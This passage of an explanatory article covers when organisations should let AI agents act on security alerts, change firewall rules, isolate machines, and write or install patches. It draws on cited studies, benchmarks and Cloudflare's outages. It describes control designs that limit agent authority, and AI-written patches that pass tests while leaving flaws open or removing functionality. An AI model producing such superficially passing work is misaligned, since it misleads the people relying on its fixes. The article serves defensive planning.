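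Ignoring an alarm is also a delegated decision, and Canale shows how risky it can be. In the simulation, a language model could close an alert if it was at least 70% confident that the alert was harmless. It removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. The loose cut-off may explain these missed attacks. With the invented figures above, the system should ignore an alarm only if p is below 5%, but a 70% cut-off lets it discard alarms that have a 30% chance of being real. Canale got better results when a fixed policy sent the highest-risk alerts to analysts before the model saw them. With only the remaining alerts to decide, Gemini 4 discarded none of 25 attacks in the first three simulated networks, but it discarded four in three new ones.

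### When losses are uncertain, linked or catastrophic

Nobody knows S, the loss averted, exactly. If it could be anything from £500,000 to £8m, the threshold for acting falls from 89% to 33% across that range, and the threshold for asking falls from 18% to 1%. The calculation is still useful, because an alarm between 18% and 33% should go to a person whichever estimate is right. An alarm at 50% needs a better estimate of the loss, because the choice between acting and asking depends on it.

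The rule also treats each alarm separately. Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs £500 and rightly isolating one prevents a £50,000 loss. With f at 0.1 and k at 0.8, the threshold for acting is about 7%, so the detector's average alarm is enough to justify isolating a laptop. But the detector raises 1,000 false alarms per million events, and wrongly isolating 1,000 laptops would cost far more than 1,000 times £500, so the organisation still needs to cap how many laptops the system may isolate.

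One error can also lead to others. An agent that wrongly isolates a server may see other machines failing to reach it, mistake the failures for an attack and isolate those machines too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this spread in a simple model of how many actions people should review. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing. When they do, an agent whose mistakes cost about a third as much as a review should take 78% of its actions unreviewed, but one whose mistakes cost 80% as much should take only 8%. These figures are illustrations rather than measurements, but they show that a rise in the cost of mistakes can remove most of the case for autonomy when errors spread.

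The rule's worst weakness is in handling rare catastrophes. A wrong action with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a £500m outage has the same expected damage as one that always costs £500,000, but a company that could pay the smaller sum many times over might not survive the larger one. Experience is also a poor guide to such risks. After 300 of these mistakes, a company has about a 74% chance of never having seen the outage, in which case it would conclude that D is close to zero.

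A catastrophic loss entered for S distorts the answer in the opposite direction. If somebody puts the averted loss at £500m, the threshold for acting falls below 1%, so by this calculation the system should act on almost anything. An organisation should not let the result override a "never act" grade, and it should ask for evidence before entering a very large loss on either side.

### Whether one or two per cent is tolerable

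Sasha Slankamenac suggested to IT-Online that leaders might accept 1% or 2% of automatic actions being wrong, which requires a precision of 99% or 98%. This error rate is easy to confuse with the share of harmless events wrongly flagged. If 1 in 10,000 events is harmful, a detector that flags 1% of harmless events is wrong in about 99% of its alarms. To be wrong in only 2% of them, it could flag about 2 in every million harmless events, rather than 10,000.

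Whether 2% is a sensible limit depends on D. Over 100 automatic actions, acting at once instead of asking gains 98·f·S on the right ones and loses 2·k·D on the wrong ones. With S at £2m, f at 0.1 and k at 0.8, the gain exceeds the loss as long as a wrong action costs less than about £12m. If a wrong action does £500,000 of damage, a 2% limit is much stricter than necessary and would hold back many actions worth taking.

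An overall error rate can also hide a group of bad decisions. If a system takes 950 actions at 99.9% certainty and 50 at 62%, it will be wrong about 2% of the time. But with the figures used here, the threshold is 67%, so those 50 actions should have gone to a person. The organisation should set and measure the error rate separately for each kind of action, and check the least certain actions within each kind.

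The analysts who worked with Khanna and colleagues had a similar tolerance to Slankamenac's. They were comfortable with automatic closure of alerts at 98% precision and with automatic prioritising at 99%. A wrong closure can leave an attacker inside the network, while a wrong priority wastes about an hour, so they set the stricter standard for what is usually the less harmful mistake. Analysts' comfort is a reasonable starting point when nobody has estimated the losses, but an organisation that has estimates should use them.

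## Letting AI change firewall rules and isolate machines

Even when the calculation shows that acting at once is better, a system still has to turn "block this attacker" into a specific firewall rule or isolation command. A mistake here can raise the damage of a wrong action from a few hundred pounds to a day's sales. Some research systems already write firewall rules. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on hardening networks by replaying attacks, mentions Agent-NIRS, which uses a language model to generate them from intrusion alerts.

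### One block, from alert to withdrawal

Suppose a monitoring program reports at 2 a.m. that an office computer is contacting 203.0.113.77 every 60 seconds, as malware often does while it waits for instructions. A careful organisation would split the agent's response into six steps.

1. Evidence: the agent collects the alert, the computer's recent connections and the name of the program making them. Separate software saves a copy that the agent cannot change.
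2. Proposed rule: the agent asks to stop this computer from reaching 203.0.113.77 for four hours, and gives its reason.
3. Automatic checks: ordinary code tests whether the agent may make this kind of change, whether the rule would override an existing permission, and what legitimate traffic it would have stopped in the past.
4. Installation with an expiry time: the firewall applies the rule and removes it at 6 a.m., even if the agent has crashed by then.
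5. Monitoring: software watches for signs of harm, such as a fall in orders or a rise in failed log-ons, and withdraws the rule if they appear.
6. Renewal or withdrawal: before 6 a.m., somebody reviews the evidence and either extends the rule or lets it lapse.

The expiry time limits the damage of a mistake. If a wrong rule loses £2,000 an hour in orders, it costs £8,000 when it expires after four hours, but about £126,000 when it stays in place unnoticed from Friday evening until Monday morning. Expiry also helps a real attacker, because malware that tries to connect every minute will get through within a minute of the rule lapsing. If nobody answers, it is safer to extend a narrow block on one address, up to a fixed limit, but a block that affects many people should lapse.

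Whoever reviews the rule needs more than a log of blocked attempts, because malware and harmless update programs both keep trying to connect after a block.

### Why the order of rules matters

Many firewalls check their rules from the top and apply the first one that matches. *Access control rule order*, in Cisco's firewall documentation, describes this as the usual behaviour. The main exception is a "monitor" rule, after which the firewall keeps checking the rules below it.

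Suppose the agent finds two more suspicious addresses near the first and proposes to block the whole range, 203.0.113.0/24, which covers the 256 addresses from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255. One of them, 203.0.113.20, belongs to the company's payment provider. An older rule lets the tills reach it on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. With the new rule at the top, the list begins:

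1. deny 203.0.113.0/24
2. allow 203.0.113.20, port 443

When a customer pays by card, the till tries to connect to 203.0.113.20. The connection matches the first rule, so the firewall drops it without checking the second. Card payments stop even though the rule that permits them is still there, so a technician who sees that rule may conclude that the firewall is working.

The agent had a sensible reason for putting its rule at the top. Office firewalls often have a general rule that lets staff browse the web, and a block placed below it would not affect web traffic. The block belongs above the general rule but below the specific exceptions. IBM's *Firewall rule order* shows this safe arrangement, with a rule allowing web traffic to one machine placed above a rule blocking that machine's whole address range. Blocking only the three suspicious addresses would be safer still.

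Code can catch this mistake by comparing the new rule with every "allow" rule below it and reporting any overlap. The code has to read all the rules that apply, which may be in more than one list. Google Cloud's *Evaluation order for firewall policies and rules*, for example, describes several layers of policy that the firewall evaluates in turn.

The grades proposed earlier require a person's approval before the system blocks a whole range. But a reviewer woken at 2 a.m. may not know who owns 203.0.113.20, so they need the result of this check as much as the software does.

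### Comparing a rule with recorded traffic

Another check replays recorded connections against the old and new rules and reports every connection that the old rules would allow and the new ones would block. If the shop takes 1,500 card payments a day, 30 days of records contain about 45,000 connections to the payment provider, and the proposed rule would have blocked them all. The check can then reject the rule or send it back for the agent to narrow.

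Suppose that a finance server sends a file to a supplier at 203.0.113.45 once a quarter, and last did so 60 days ago. The check of past traffic misses this job because it covers only 30 days of records. The check for "allow" rules misses it too, because the job relies on the general rule for web traffic and has no rule of its own. If the block is still in place when the next transfer is due a month later, the file doesn't arrive.

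A job that runs every 91 days has only about a one in three chance of appearing in a 30-day record, but it would appear in 100 days of records if it ran on schedule. Storing a record of every connection for that long is expensive, but the check needs only the date on which each machine last contacted each address and port. An organisation could keep that summary for more than a year, which would also cover annual jobs.

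The expiry time protects some of the traffic that the records miss. A one-day block has about a 1 in 91 chance of coinciding with the quarterly job, while a permanent block is certain to stop it. An organisation can therefore accept a short history for a short block, but it should require a longer history before making the block permanent.

Comparing a proposed rule with recorded traffic does not show which connections are legitimate. Even a correct block will usually stop some recorded traffic, and an attacker who has been inside for a month looks like a regular user in the records. Code could let the agent proceed if the rule would affect only connections from the suspected machine, and send the rule to a person if other machines had used the address it would block.

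### What the system may never block or isolate

Some connections are so important that an AI system should not be able to block them, whatever evidence it has. These connections go on a never-block list, which is enforced by the code that checks each rule. The list might include the payment provider, the servers that translate website names into addresses, the backup system, and the connections staff use to control the firewall.

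An attacker who takes over a machine on the never-block list is partly protected from automatic defence. The list should therefore be short and confidential, and each entry should name a port as well as an address where possible. Each entry also needs someone on call who can authorise a block, since only the AI is barred from making one.

The same list should cover isolation, because isolating some machines does much more harm than isolating others. An isolated laptop loses email, shared files and video calls. Security products usually keep their own connection to the laptop open, so staff can examine it and release it remotely.

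A domain controller is a server that checks passwords and decides who may log on to a Windows network. If a company has several and isolates one, the others may take over with little disruption. Isolating a company's only domain controller can prevent everyone from logging on, including the security staff who need to reverse the isolation. But leaving it connected may be worse, because an attacker who controls it can take over every account. A person should make this decision, preferably following a plan the company has rehearsed.

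A hospital infusion pump usually keeps running at its set rate after losing its network connection, and a bedside monitor usually still sounds its alarm in the room. But the monitor may no longer alert the nurses' station, so a patient could deteriorate without anyone noticing. Security software may have no record that a patient is attached to the device. Blocking all connections except those needed for care is often safer than isolating the device, provided that the hospital has identified those connections beforehand.

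### Letting the AI propose and ordinary code decide

All these checks depend on separating the AI from the firewall. The AI investigates and requests an action, and ordinary code carries it out only if it falls within fixed limits. Researchers have focused less on this separation than on what agents can do. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 papers published up to March 2026 and concluded that researchers had built agents that can act but had not yet bounded their authority or made their behaviour auditable.

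In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) built and tested a version of the propose-then-check design. Each agent consists of three files. A manifest lists the actions the agent may request, the facts each report must contain and how many searches the agent may make. A prompt contains instructions for investigating, and a context file describes the local network. The agent can read logs but cannot change anything. It sends its final report in a fixed format, and ordinary code blocks the traffic only if the report is complete and the manifest permits the action.

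The test used a small emulated company network and an attack modelled on DarkSide, the ransomware gang behind the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline fuel company. One agent looked for malware communicating with its owner, and another for stolen data leaving the network. Three language models each ran both agents three times, for a total of 18 trials.

| Outcome | Trials | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
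| Valid block | 13 | The code accepted the report and blocked the traffic. |
| Schema failure | 4 | The final report was missing or malformed, so the code refused to act. |
| No action | 1 | The report was valid but did not confirm an attack. |
| Unsupported action | 0 | The agent requested something its manifest does not permit. |
| Budget exhausted | 0 | The agent ran out of searches or time. |
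| Ungrounded target | 0 | The agent named a target that was not in the logs it had seen. |

The code did not yet enforce the last check during the trials, so Barbieri and colleagues applied it to the blocks afterwards. In the 13 successful trials, the block came 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt, and the attack got no further than the first machine. In the other five, the attack infected seven machines and took four files. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, and the older GPT-4o-mini in two.

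The named outcomes help the operator identify what to repair, but strict checking has a drawback. In all four schema failures, the attack ran to completion after the check rejected the model's output. In three of them, GPT-4o-mini analysed the suspicious servers in ordinary prose and never produced a report. In the fourth, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight reports during its investigation but left the report out of its last message. It is sensible not to guess at the meaning of such output, but a rejection should trigger a fallback, such as a request for a corrected report, a call to an analyst or a playbook that isolates the machine.

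One successful trial shows why firewall rules should specify ports. The same outside address received harmless monitoring data on port 9200 and malware traffic on port 8888. The agent identified the malware connection, and the system blocked only that one. A rule against the whole address would have cut off the monitoring too.

Every trial contained an attack, so the results don't show how often the agents would block harmless traffic. The prototype also lacks expiring blocks and exceptions for particular kinds of machine. If the payment provider appeared in the logs, a well-formed request to block it would pass every check in the table. A forged log entry could prompt such a request, although the manifest would still limit what the agent could request. An organisation using this design would therefore need to add the never-block list and the traffic comparison.

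### How well response agents perform in simulation

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that playbooks already isolate and rebuild machines on live networks without a person's approval. But they know of no defender in live use that learned its responses through reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error. The evidence for such defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks.

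The best-known tests are the CAGE challenges, contests run by a defence research partnership between five allied countries. In the fourth, five defending agents each protect part of a simulated company network over 500 steps. They can remove malicious processes, restore machines from clean copies or block traffic between zones. The team loses points when simulated users cannot work or reach a service and when the attacker disrupts a system, so a score closer to zero is better.

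KEEP and H-MARL Expert, two reinforcement-learning defenders with published code, are the standard comparisons. Rice and colleagues reran them and got scores of −191 for KEEP and −131 for H-MARL Expert, close to the published ones. They then changed the attacker's preferences so that it took control of machines faster and spent more effort on disruption. The attacker had no new techniques, but both defenders lost about six times as many points. An organisation that trained a defender against one simulated attacker would have little reason to trust it against another.

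The scores are also a poor guide to how many unnecessary actions a defender takes. Only 45.6% of KEEP's restorations were correct by its own criterion. In the simulation, the team loses one point for each restoration and users may lose some work, but on a real network a restoration can destroy unsaved files. A simple set of rules was right more often (65.2%) but scored far worse, mainly because the simulator deducted points for commands sent to busy agents. The simulator discards those commands without reporting an error.

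Small differences between defenders' scores mean little. Two identical copies of a defender can differ by up to 14.9 points over the same 100 simulated attacks, and 4.65 points separate first and second place on the contest's leaderboard. Retraining can change a defender's score more. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a corrected version of its published method, the scores ranged from −190 to −317. A company that adapted such a defender to its own network would have to test the result of each training run.

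Language models have done worse in this contest, though the published comparison used models that are now old. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested a team run by GPT-4o-mini and a team based on KEEP against several attackers. The language-model team averaged −2,547 and the KEEP team −493. Against one attacker, the language models scored worse than having no defenders, which Castro and colleagues attribute partly to the contest's scoring. They ran each test only twice, and the prompt did not tell the models how the contest was scored.

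The language models also took 104 times as long, but that was still no more than about two seconds per decision, which is fast enough for most real intrusions. Their misreadings are more worrying. They sometimes attributed a warning to the wrong colleague, and until the prompt defined "remove", they took it to mean disconnecting a machine rather than deleting malicious processes. In a live system, code that accepts only precisely defined actions would guard against the second mistake but not the first.

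A newer approach gives a language model a smaller role. *Ask the Expert* (2026) has the model advise a reinforcement-learning defender during training, and tests this on the first two CAGE challenges. Code validates the advice, limits it to a short list of actions and lets it expire, much as a company might treat a proposed firewall rule.

### An agent that plans the whole response

Containment is the first part of a response. Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, built an agent that also plans how to preserve evidence, remove the attacker and restore services. It uses a fairly small language model, with 14 billion parameters, trained on 50,000 examples. At each step the model proposes three actions, simulates the recovery that might follow each one, and picks the action with the shortest expected recovery. If the next alerts differ from the model's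 predictions, the agent uses GPT-5.2 to generate another explanation of the attack.

Gao and colleagues compared the agent with three larger models from 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The agent's plans led to recovery up to 23% faster, with similar failure rates. Recovery time was based on the number of actions rather than minutes. Each action counted as one unit of time, or two if it was unnecessary, and a plan that never achieved recovery counted as 20. Isolating a machine therefore counted the same as scanning and reconfiguring a set of systems, although Gao and colleagues estimate that the first takes seconds and the second about half an hour. GPT-5.2 judged which actions were unnecessary, even though it had also helped the agent revise its plans.

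The test used recorded incidents, so no action could interrupt a real service. The agent was also worst at predicting alerts during normal activity, which makes up most of the activity on a real network. It took an average of 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan, leaving only nine minutes of the 29-minute average breakout time reported by CrowdStrike. A company could use a playbook to isolate the first machine and let an agent like this plan the slower recovery work.

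### Cloudflare's outage of December 2025

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and its web application firewall inspects that traffic for attacks. In early December 2025, React's developers disclosed a flaw in React Server Components, software used to build websites, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. TechInformed reported that the React team gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

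On the day of the outage, Cloudflare's engineers began increasing the amount of each request that the firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect customers from the flaw (Cloudflare, 2025). They rolled out this change gradually, and during the rollout they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at that moment, so they turned it off using a different system, which sends a change to every server within seconds.

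That second change caused the outage. To turn off the tool, the engineers followed a standard procedure and used a "killswitch", which disables a firewall rule. They had never used it on a rule that runs another set of rules. Cloudflare's older software correctly skipped the disabled rule, but a years-old bug made it look for the results the rule would have produced. There were none, so the software failed and returned an error to the visitor.

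The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Automated alerts led staff to declare an incident at 08:50. They reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal at 09:12. The incident affected only customers who used both the older software and a particular set of Cloudflare's rules, but those customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare carries.

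People made both changes without an AI agent. An agent with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, since turning off an unneeded test tool looks harmless and the procedure allowed it. Code that checked only whether the action was permitted would have approved it. Comparing the old and new rules against a traffic log would have found nothing, because the change did not alter which traffic the firewall was meant to block. Sending real requests through a test copy of the older software would have exposed the bug if the copy used the affected rules.

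The most dependable safeguard would have been to apply the second change to a few servers at first, as the engineers were already doing with the first change. The delay would have mattered little, because turning off the tool wasn't urgent. Automatic reversal would also have helped, since the change was reversed 21 minutes after the incident was declared.

Cloudflare had a longer outage on 18 November, after an automatic update to a machine-learning system that identifies bots. *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing further failures, traced both outages to changes to settings that reached the whole network at once. The company already released new software in stages and reversed it automatically if something went wrong, but it had not done the same for settings. It acknowledged that instant changes are useful but "rarely necessary".

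Cloudflare had closed most of that gap by May 2026, according to its *Code Orange* (2026). A new system releases settings gradually, monitors their effects and reverses harmful changes. If a server receives settings it cannot read, it keeps using the last ones that worked. If it has none, some services let traffic through with reduced functions. This keeps websites available, but it also lets attacks through when the failed service is a security check, so an organisation has to decide for each service whether a failure should let traffic through or block it.

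In February 2026, Cloudflare had another outage when it tried to automate the removal of customers' address ranges from its network, which staff had previously done by hand. The automation was part of the same programme to make changes safer.

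## Letting AI rank, write and install patches

A firewall rule can keep attackers away from a vulnerability for a while, but only a patch removes it. AI systems can help choose which vulnerabilities to fix first, write the patches and install them. A good ranking puts flaws at the bottom only if they turn out not to matter, a good patch fixes the flaw without breaking anything else, and a good installation date balances the risk of a faulty patch against the risk of an attack. A system that does one of these jobs well may do another badly, so an organisation should gather evidence and decide on the system's authority for each job separately.

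### What the ranking systems measure

Large organisations have more known vulnerabilities than their staff can fix at once. Four public systems help them choose.

- CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10. The usual score reflects how an attacker would reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, and how much data or service it could expose, alter or interrupt. It does not cover whether anyone is attacking.
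- EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, is a statistical model that estimates the chance that somebody, somewhere, will exploit the vulnerability in the next 30 days.
- The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, or KEV, is a list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. A vulnerability joins the list only after the agency has evidence that attackers have used it.
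- SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, is a decision tree. In the version for organisations that install patches, staff answer four questions: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether attackers could automate the attack, and how much harm it would do. The answers lead to "defer", "scheduled", "out of cycle" (sooner than the next routine round) or "immediate".

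The table applies all four to three invented vulnerabilities in one company.

| Vulnerable system | CVSS | EPSS | On the KEV list | SSVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll database, reachable only from the finance office | 9.8 | 1% | No | Scheduled |
| Remote-access gateway, open to the internet | 8.1 | 30% | No | Out of cycle |
| Print server on a test network with no internet connection | 7.2 | 90% | Yes | Scheduled |

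CVSS puts the database first and the print server last, and EPSS reverses that order. The KEV list puts the print server first and doesn't distinguish between the other two. SSVC puts the gateway first, assuming someone has published an easily automated attack on it. Organisations can adjust SSVC's decision tree, so its results here reflect one reasonable configuration.

The company should probably fix the gateway first. Criminals are attacking print servers of this type, but they would have to get into the test network before they could attack this one. Of the four methods, only SSVC accounts for that, because only SSVC uses information about the company's own systems.

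### What AI can add to a ranking

Answering the SSVC questions takes time and local knowledge. An AI agent could do some of this work, such as reading firewall rules to see whether a route to the machine exists or checking whether the vulnerable feature is switched on. Suppose it finds that a developer opened a route from the public supplier website to the payroll database last spring. That route leaves the database far more exposed than anyone thought, and it would not be reflected in any public score.

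If the agent ranks a harmless flaw too high, a technician wastes an afternoon but discovers the mistake. Nobody looks at a dangerous flaw that the agent ranks too low, so the error may stay hidden until an attacker uses the flaw. Even a year without an attack doesn't show that the ranking was right.

As with ignored alarms, checking a random sample can uncover such errors, but a small sample often misses them. Suppose the agent puts 900 vulnerabilities at the bottom of the list and is wrong about nine of them. A sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the nine. A sample of 225 has about a 92% chance, but checking that many means doing a quarter of the work the ranking was supposed to save.

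Requiring stronger evidence does less harm before lowering a priority than before raising one. The agent could raise a flaw's priority on suspicion alone, but to lower it because the flaw is "unreachable", the agent would need confirmation from ordinary code that reads the firewall rules and tries to connect. The code should repeat the check whenever the rules change. A model's judgment alone should never be enough to lower the priority of a flaw on the KEV list.

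### How far behind organisations already are

Most organisations fix only some of the vulnerabilities on even a short list, such as the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. The more than 13,000 organisations covered by Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, quoted by CyberScoop, fully fixed 26% of the KEV-listed vulnerabilities in their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix a vulnerability completely rose from 32 days to 43.

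Some of the underlying data came from Qualys, which sells vulnerability-management products. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) says the company contributed more than a billion anonymised repair records.

AI-assisted attackers are unlikely to have caused the decline. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Verizon's explanation, quoted by CyberScoop, is that organisations often have too many vulnerabilities and too little time.

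AI is likely to make the list of flaws to patch longer. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan, notes that a preview version of Claude Mythos reportedly helped find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox alone. A better ranking would help staff spend their time on the right flaws, but only writing or installing patches faster would give them more time.

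### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of AI-written patches was a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Of 42 teams, seven reached the final in August 2025. Their systems had about 143 hours to find and patch vulnerabilities in open-source programs without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the finalists' code and the competition's records.

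The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities in copies of real programs. A system could earn up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch. It could also score by judging whether a scanner's warning was correct, or by linking related findings in one report. Late submissions earned less. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from all the teams, so a system could not score by blocking only the input it had found itself.

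In the final, the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The patched flaws were 68% of the total and 80% of those found. Patches took an average of 45 minutes. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 of these flaws and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws and say teams patched 12 of them. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 software projects in a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026.

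DARPA's figure of about $152 per task covers more than patches. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, from the team that came second, shows that a task could be any successful submission, including a triggering input or a judgement on a warning. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure includes all the searching and a lot of duplicated work, so the cost of a single patch probably lies between $152 and $8,300. Neither figure includes the developer's time to review the patch.

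Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, largely because its system kept running while the second- and third-place systems stopped partway through. An organisation that relies on an agent for patches needs an alarm that goes off when the agent stops working.

The scoring also allowed mistakes that a company could not accept. A team whose submissions were right half the time lost about 6% of its points. Zhang and colleagues found that 83.8% of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with 31.7% of those from Theori, which came third. A company that installed patches as unreliable as Theori's without review would get about two bad ones for every good one.

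### How a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

Developers usually test a security patch by repeating the known attack and then running the program's own tests. A patch can pass both checks even though the flaw remains.

*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) gives an example from plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archive files. A malicious archive could write files outside the folder it was supposed to unpack into. In 2016 the developers added a check that rejected any file whose full path didn't begin with the path of that folder. If the folder was /tmp/x/target, the check rejected /tmp/x/escape.txt but accepted /tmp/x/target_EVIL/f, which is in a different folder but begins with the same characters. The developers fixed this more than nine years later by requiring a slash after "target". Until then, anyone who repeated the original attack would have seen it fail.

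People wrote that incomplete patch, and AI agents make the same kind of mistake. For each of 101 known vulnerabilities, Iranmanesh and colleagues had one agent write a patch while another tried to break it. In 41% of runs, the patch blocked the original attack, but the attacking agent then found a new way to exploit the flaw. The patching agent then had to block both attacks.

This contest improved the patches. Patches that Claude Code wrote in a single attempt blocked 78.1% of a separate set of attacks that the official fixes also blocked. With the attacking agent, the figure rose to 84.7%, though about 15% of those attacks still worked. Of the attacks that the official fixes had missed, the system blocked 62.5%, compared with 42.1% for the single attempt.

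A patch can also close the flaw by breaking the program. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on patching 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. A patch counted as a full fix only if the patched program blocked variants of the original attack, gave the same output on harmless inputs as a correctly patched version, and passed its tests.

| Agent | Blocks the original attack | Blocks the variants too | Full fix |
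|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Codex wrote 81 patches that stopped the original attack but were not full fixes. In 41 of them, it added a check near where the program crashed, so the bad data could still do damage elsewhere. Another agent stopped a crash in nDPI, a program that identifies network traffic, by deleting the code that extracts details of encrypted connections. A security team might rely on that function.

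Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's share of full fixes only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and 67 of the flaws were not fixed by any of the 11 agents. Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose real cause lies away from the crash, which makes them harder to fix, so agents would probably do better on a typical vulnerability. Results on older tests may be too high because the models may have memorised the developers' published patches. On one of these tests, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the published ones.

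Other studies also find that passing patches are often wrong, though the rates depend on the flaws and the agents. Zhang and colleagues tried two agents running the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the competition's flaws. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's passing patches and 46% of the other's. *CodeMechanic* (2026) reports 51 patches that stopped the original attack, 17 of which broke something the program was supposed to do.

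In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), 10.3% of AI-written security patches left the flaw open without breaking anything. Such a patch is more dangerous than one that crashes, because nobody has a reason to look at it again.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a patch is right. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of AI-written patches for ordinary software, describes an audit of 877 patches that had passed their tests. Of these, 68 failed when the auditors ran all the developers' tests, and 260 behaved differently from the official fix on at least one new input. The auditors examined 77 of those 260 and judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51. Deciding requires knowing what the program was meant to do with an unusual input, which its developers may never have written down.

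AI has an easier job when a correct patch exists and only needs adapting to an older version of the program. This could help a hospital that cannot upgrade a certified system. In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026), the best tool adapted 36 of 45 patches (80%) so that they blocked the known attack and passed the developers' test. The share of full fixes is probably lower, since the study did not require the patches to block variants of the attack.

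An organisation can make its own checks stricter than that. It can hide some attacks from the agent that writes the patch and have a second agent look for new ones. It can also run harmless inputs through the program before and after the patch and compare the results, which Shen and colleagues recommend when there is no correct patch to compare with. Some differences may be intended, so a developer who knows the program still has to judge them. An agent that writes patches should therefore propose them and leave the decision to release them to somebody else.

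### When to install a patch

Most organisations rely on vendors to write patches for the software they buy, and decide only when to install them. If they wait, other users may discover any faults in a patch first, but attackers have longer to exploit the vulnerability.

Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, were the first to model this trade-off. They studied 112 patches from around 1999 to 2001 and found that vendors had later revised or withdrawn 20 (18%). Half of those faults went undiscovered for more than 17 days. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later built a related model for large organisations.

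Suppose a new patch has a 3% chance of causing a £200,000 failure, and that chance halves every five days as other users find its faults. An attack exploiting the vulnerability would cost the company £2m. Installing the patch at once has an expected failure cost of £6,000. Each day of waiting reduces that cost but adds to the risk of an attack. The expected cost of that added risk is £200 a day if the daily chance of exploitation is 0.01%, and £2,000 a day if it is 0.1%.

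| Install after | Expected cost of a faulty patch | Total at 0.01% a day | Total at 0.1% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | £6,000 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| 5 days | £3,000 | £4,000 | £13,000 |
| 10 days | £1,500 | £3,500 | £21,500 |
| 15 days | £750 | £3,750 | £30,750 |
| 20 days | £375 | £4,375 | £40,375 |

At 0.1% a day, the company should install the patch at once, because the first day of waiting would cut the expected failure cost by only about £780 and add £2,000 of risk. At 0.01%, it should wait about ten days, after which another day of waiting costs more than it saves.

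The best delay can also be calculated directly. If q is the initial chance of failure, C its cost, H the number of days in which the chance halves, r the daily chance of exploitation and L the loss it would cause, then:

best delay = H × log₂(0.693·q·C / (H·r·L))

If the result is negative, the company should not wait. When r is 0.01%, the term in brackets is 4.16 and the delay is 10.3 days.

Beattie and colleagues proposed a slightly different rule, which is to install the patch as soon as the expected cost of patching is no higher than the expected cost of not patching. With the figures above, and ignoring the labour of installation, that gives about nine days at 0.01%, which is close to the best answer. But at 0.1% it gives about two days, and the total expected cost is nearly £9,000 instead of £6,000. Their rule is to wait until the two costs are equal, whereas the total is lowest when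 waiting one more day would add as much risk as it removes.

The hardest figure to estimate is r. EPSS counts exploitation anywhere, so a score of 30% does not mean the company has a 30% chance of being attacked in the next month. Beattie and colleagues concluded that each organisation has to estimate its own chance of attack. For organisations without such an estimate, they suggested installing patches 10 or 30 days after release, the points after which new faults in their sample became less frequent.

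Waiting to install a patch works only because other people install it sooner and find its faults. Beattie and colleagues admit in a footnote that their advice would be much less effective if everyone followed it. If every company used the same AI system with the same ten-day delay, few people would be left to find the faults in those ten days.

### What AI-written exploits change

Attackers can find the flaw a patch fixes by comparing the program before and after. Turning that into a working attack still takes some skill and time, but language models can now help write the code, as Tuncdogan notes in the RUSI commentary. If AI cuts the work to hours, r rises soon after the patch comes out, when waiting to install it would otherwise be most useful.

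In the example, each doubling of r shortens the best delay by five days, from about ten days at 0.01% to five at 0.02% and almost none at 0.04%. If AI made attacks four times more likely, immediate installation would therefore be justified.

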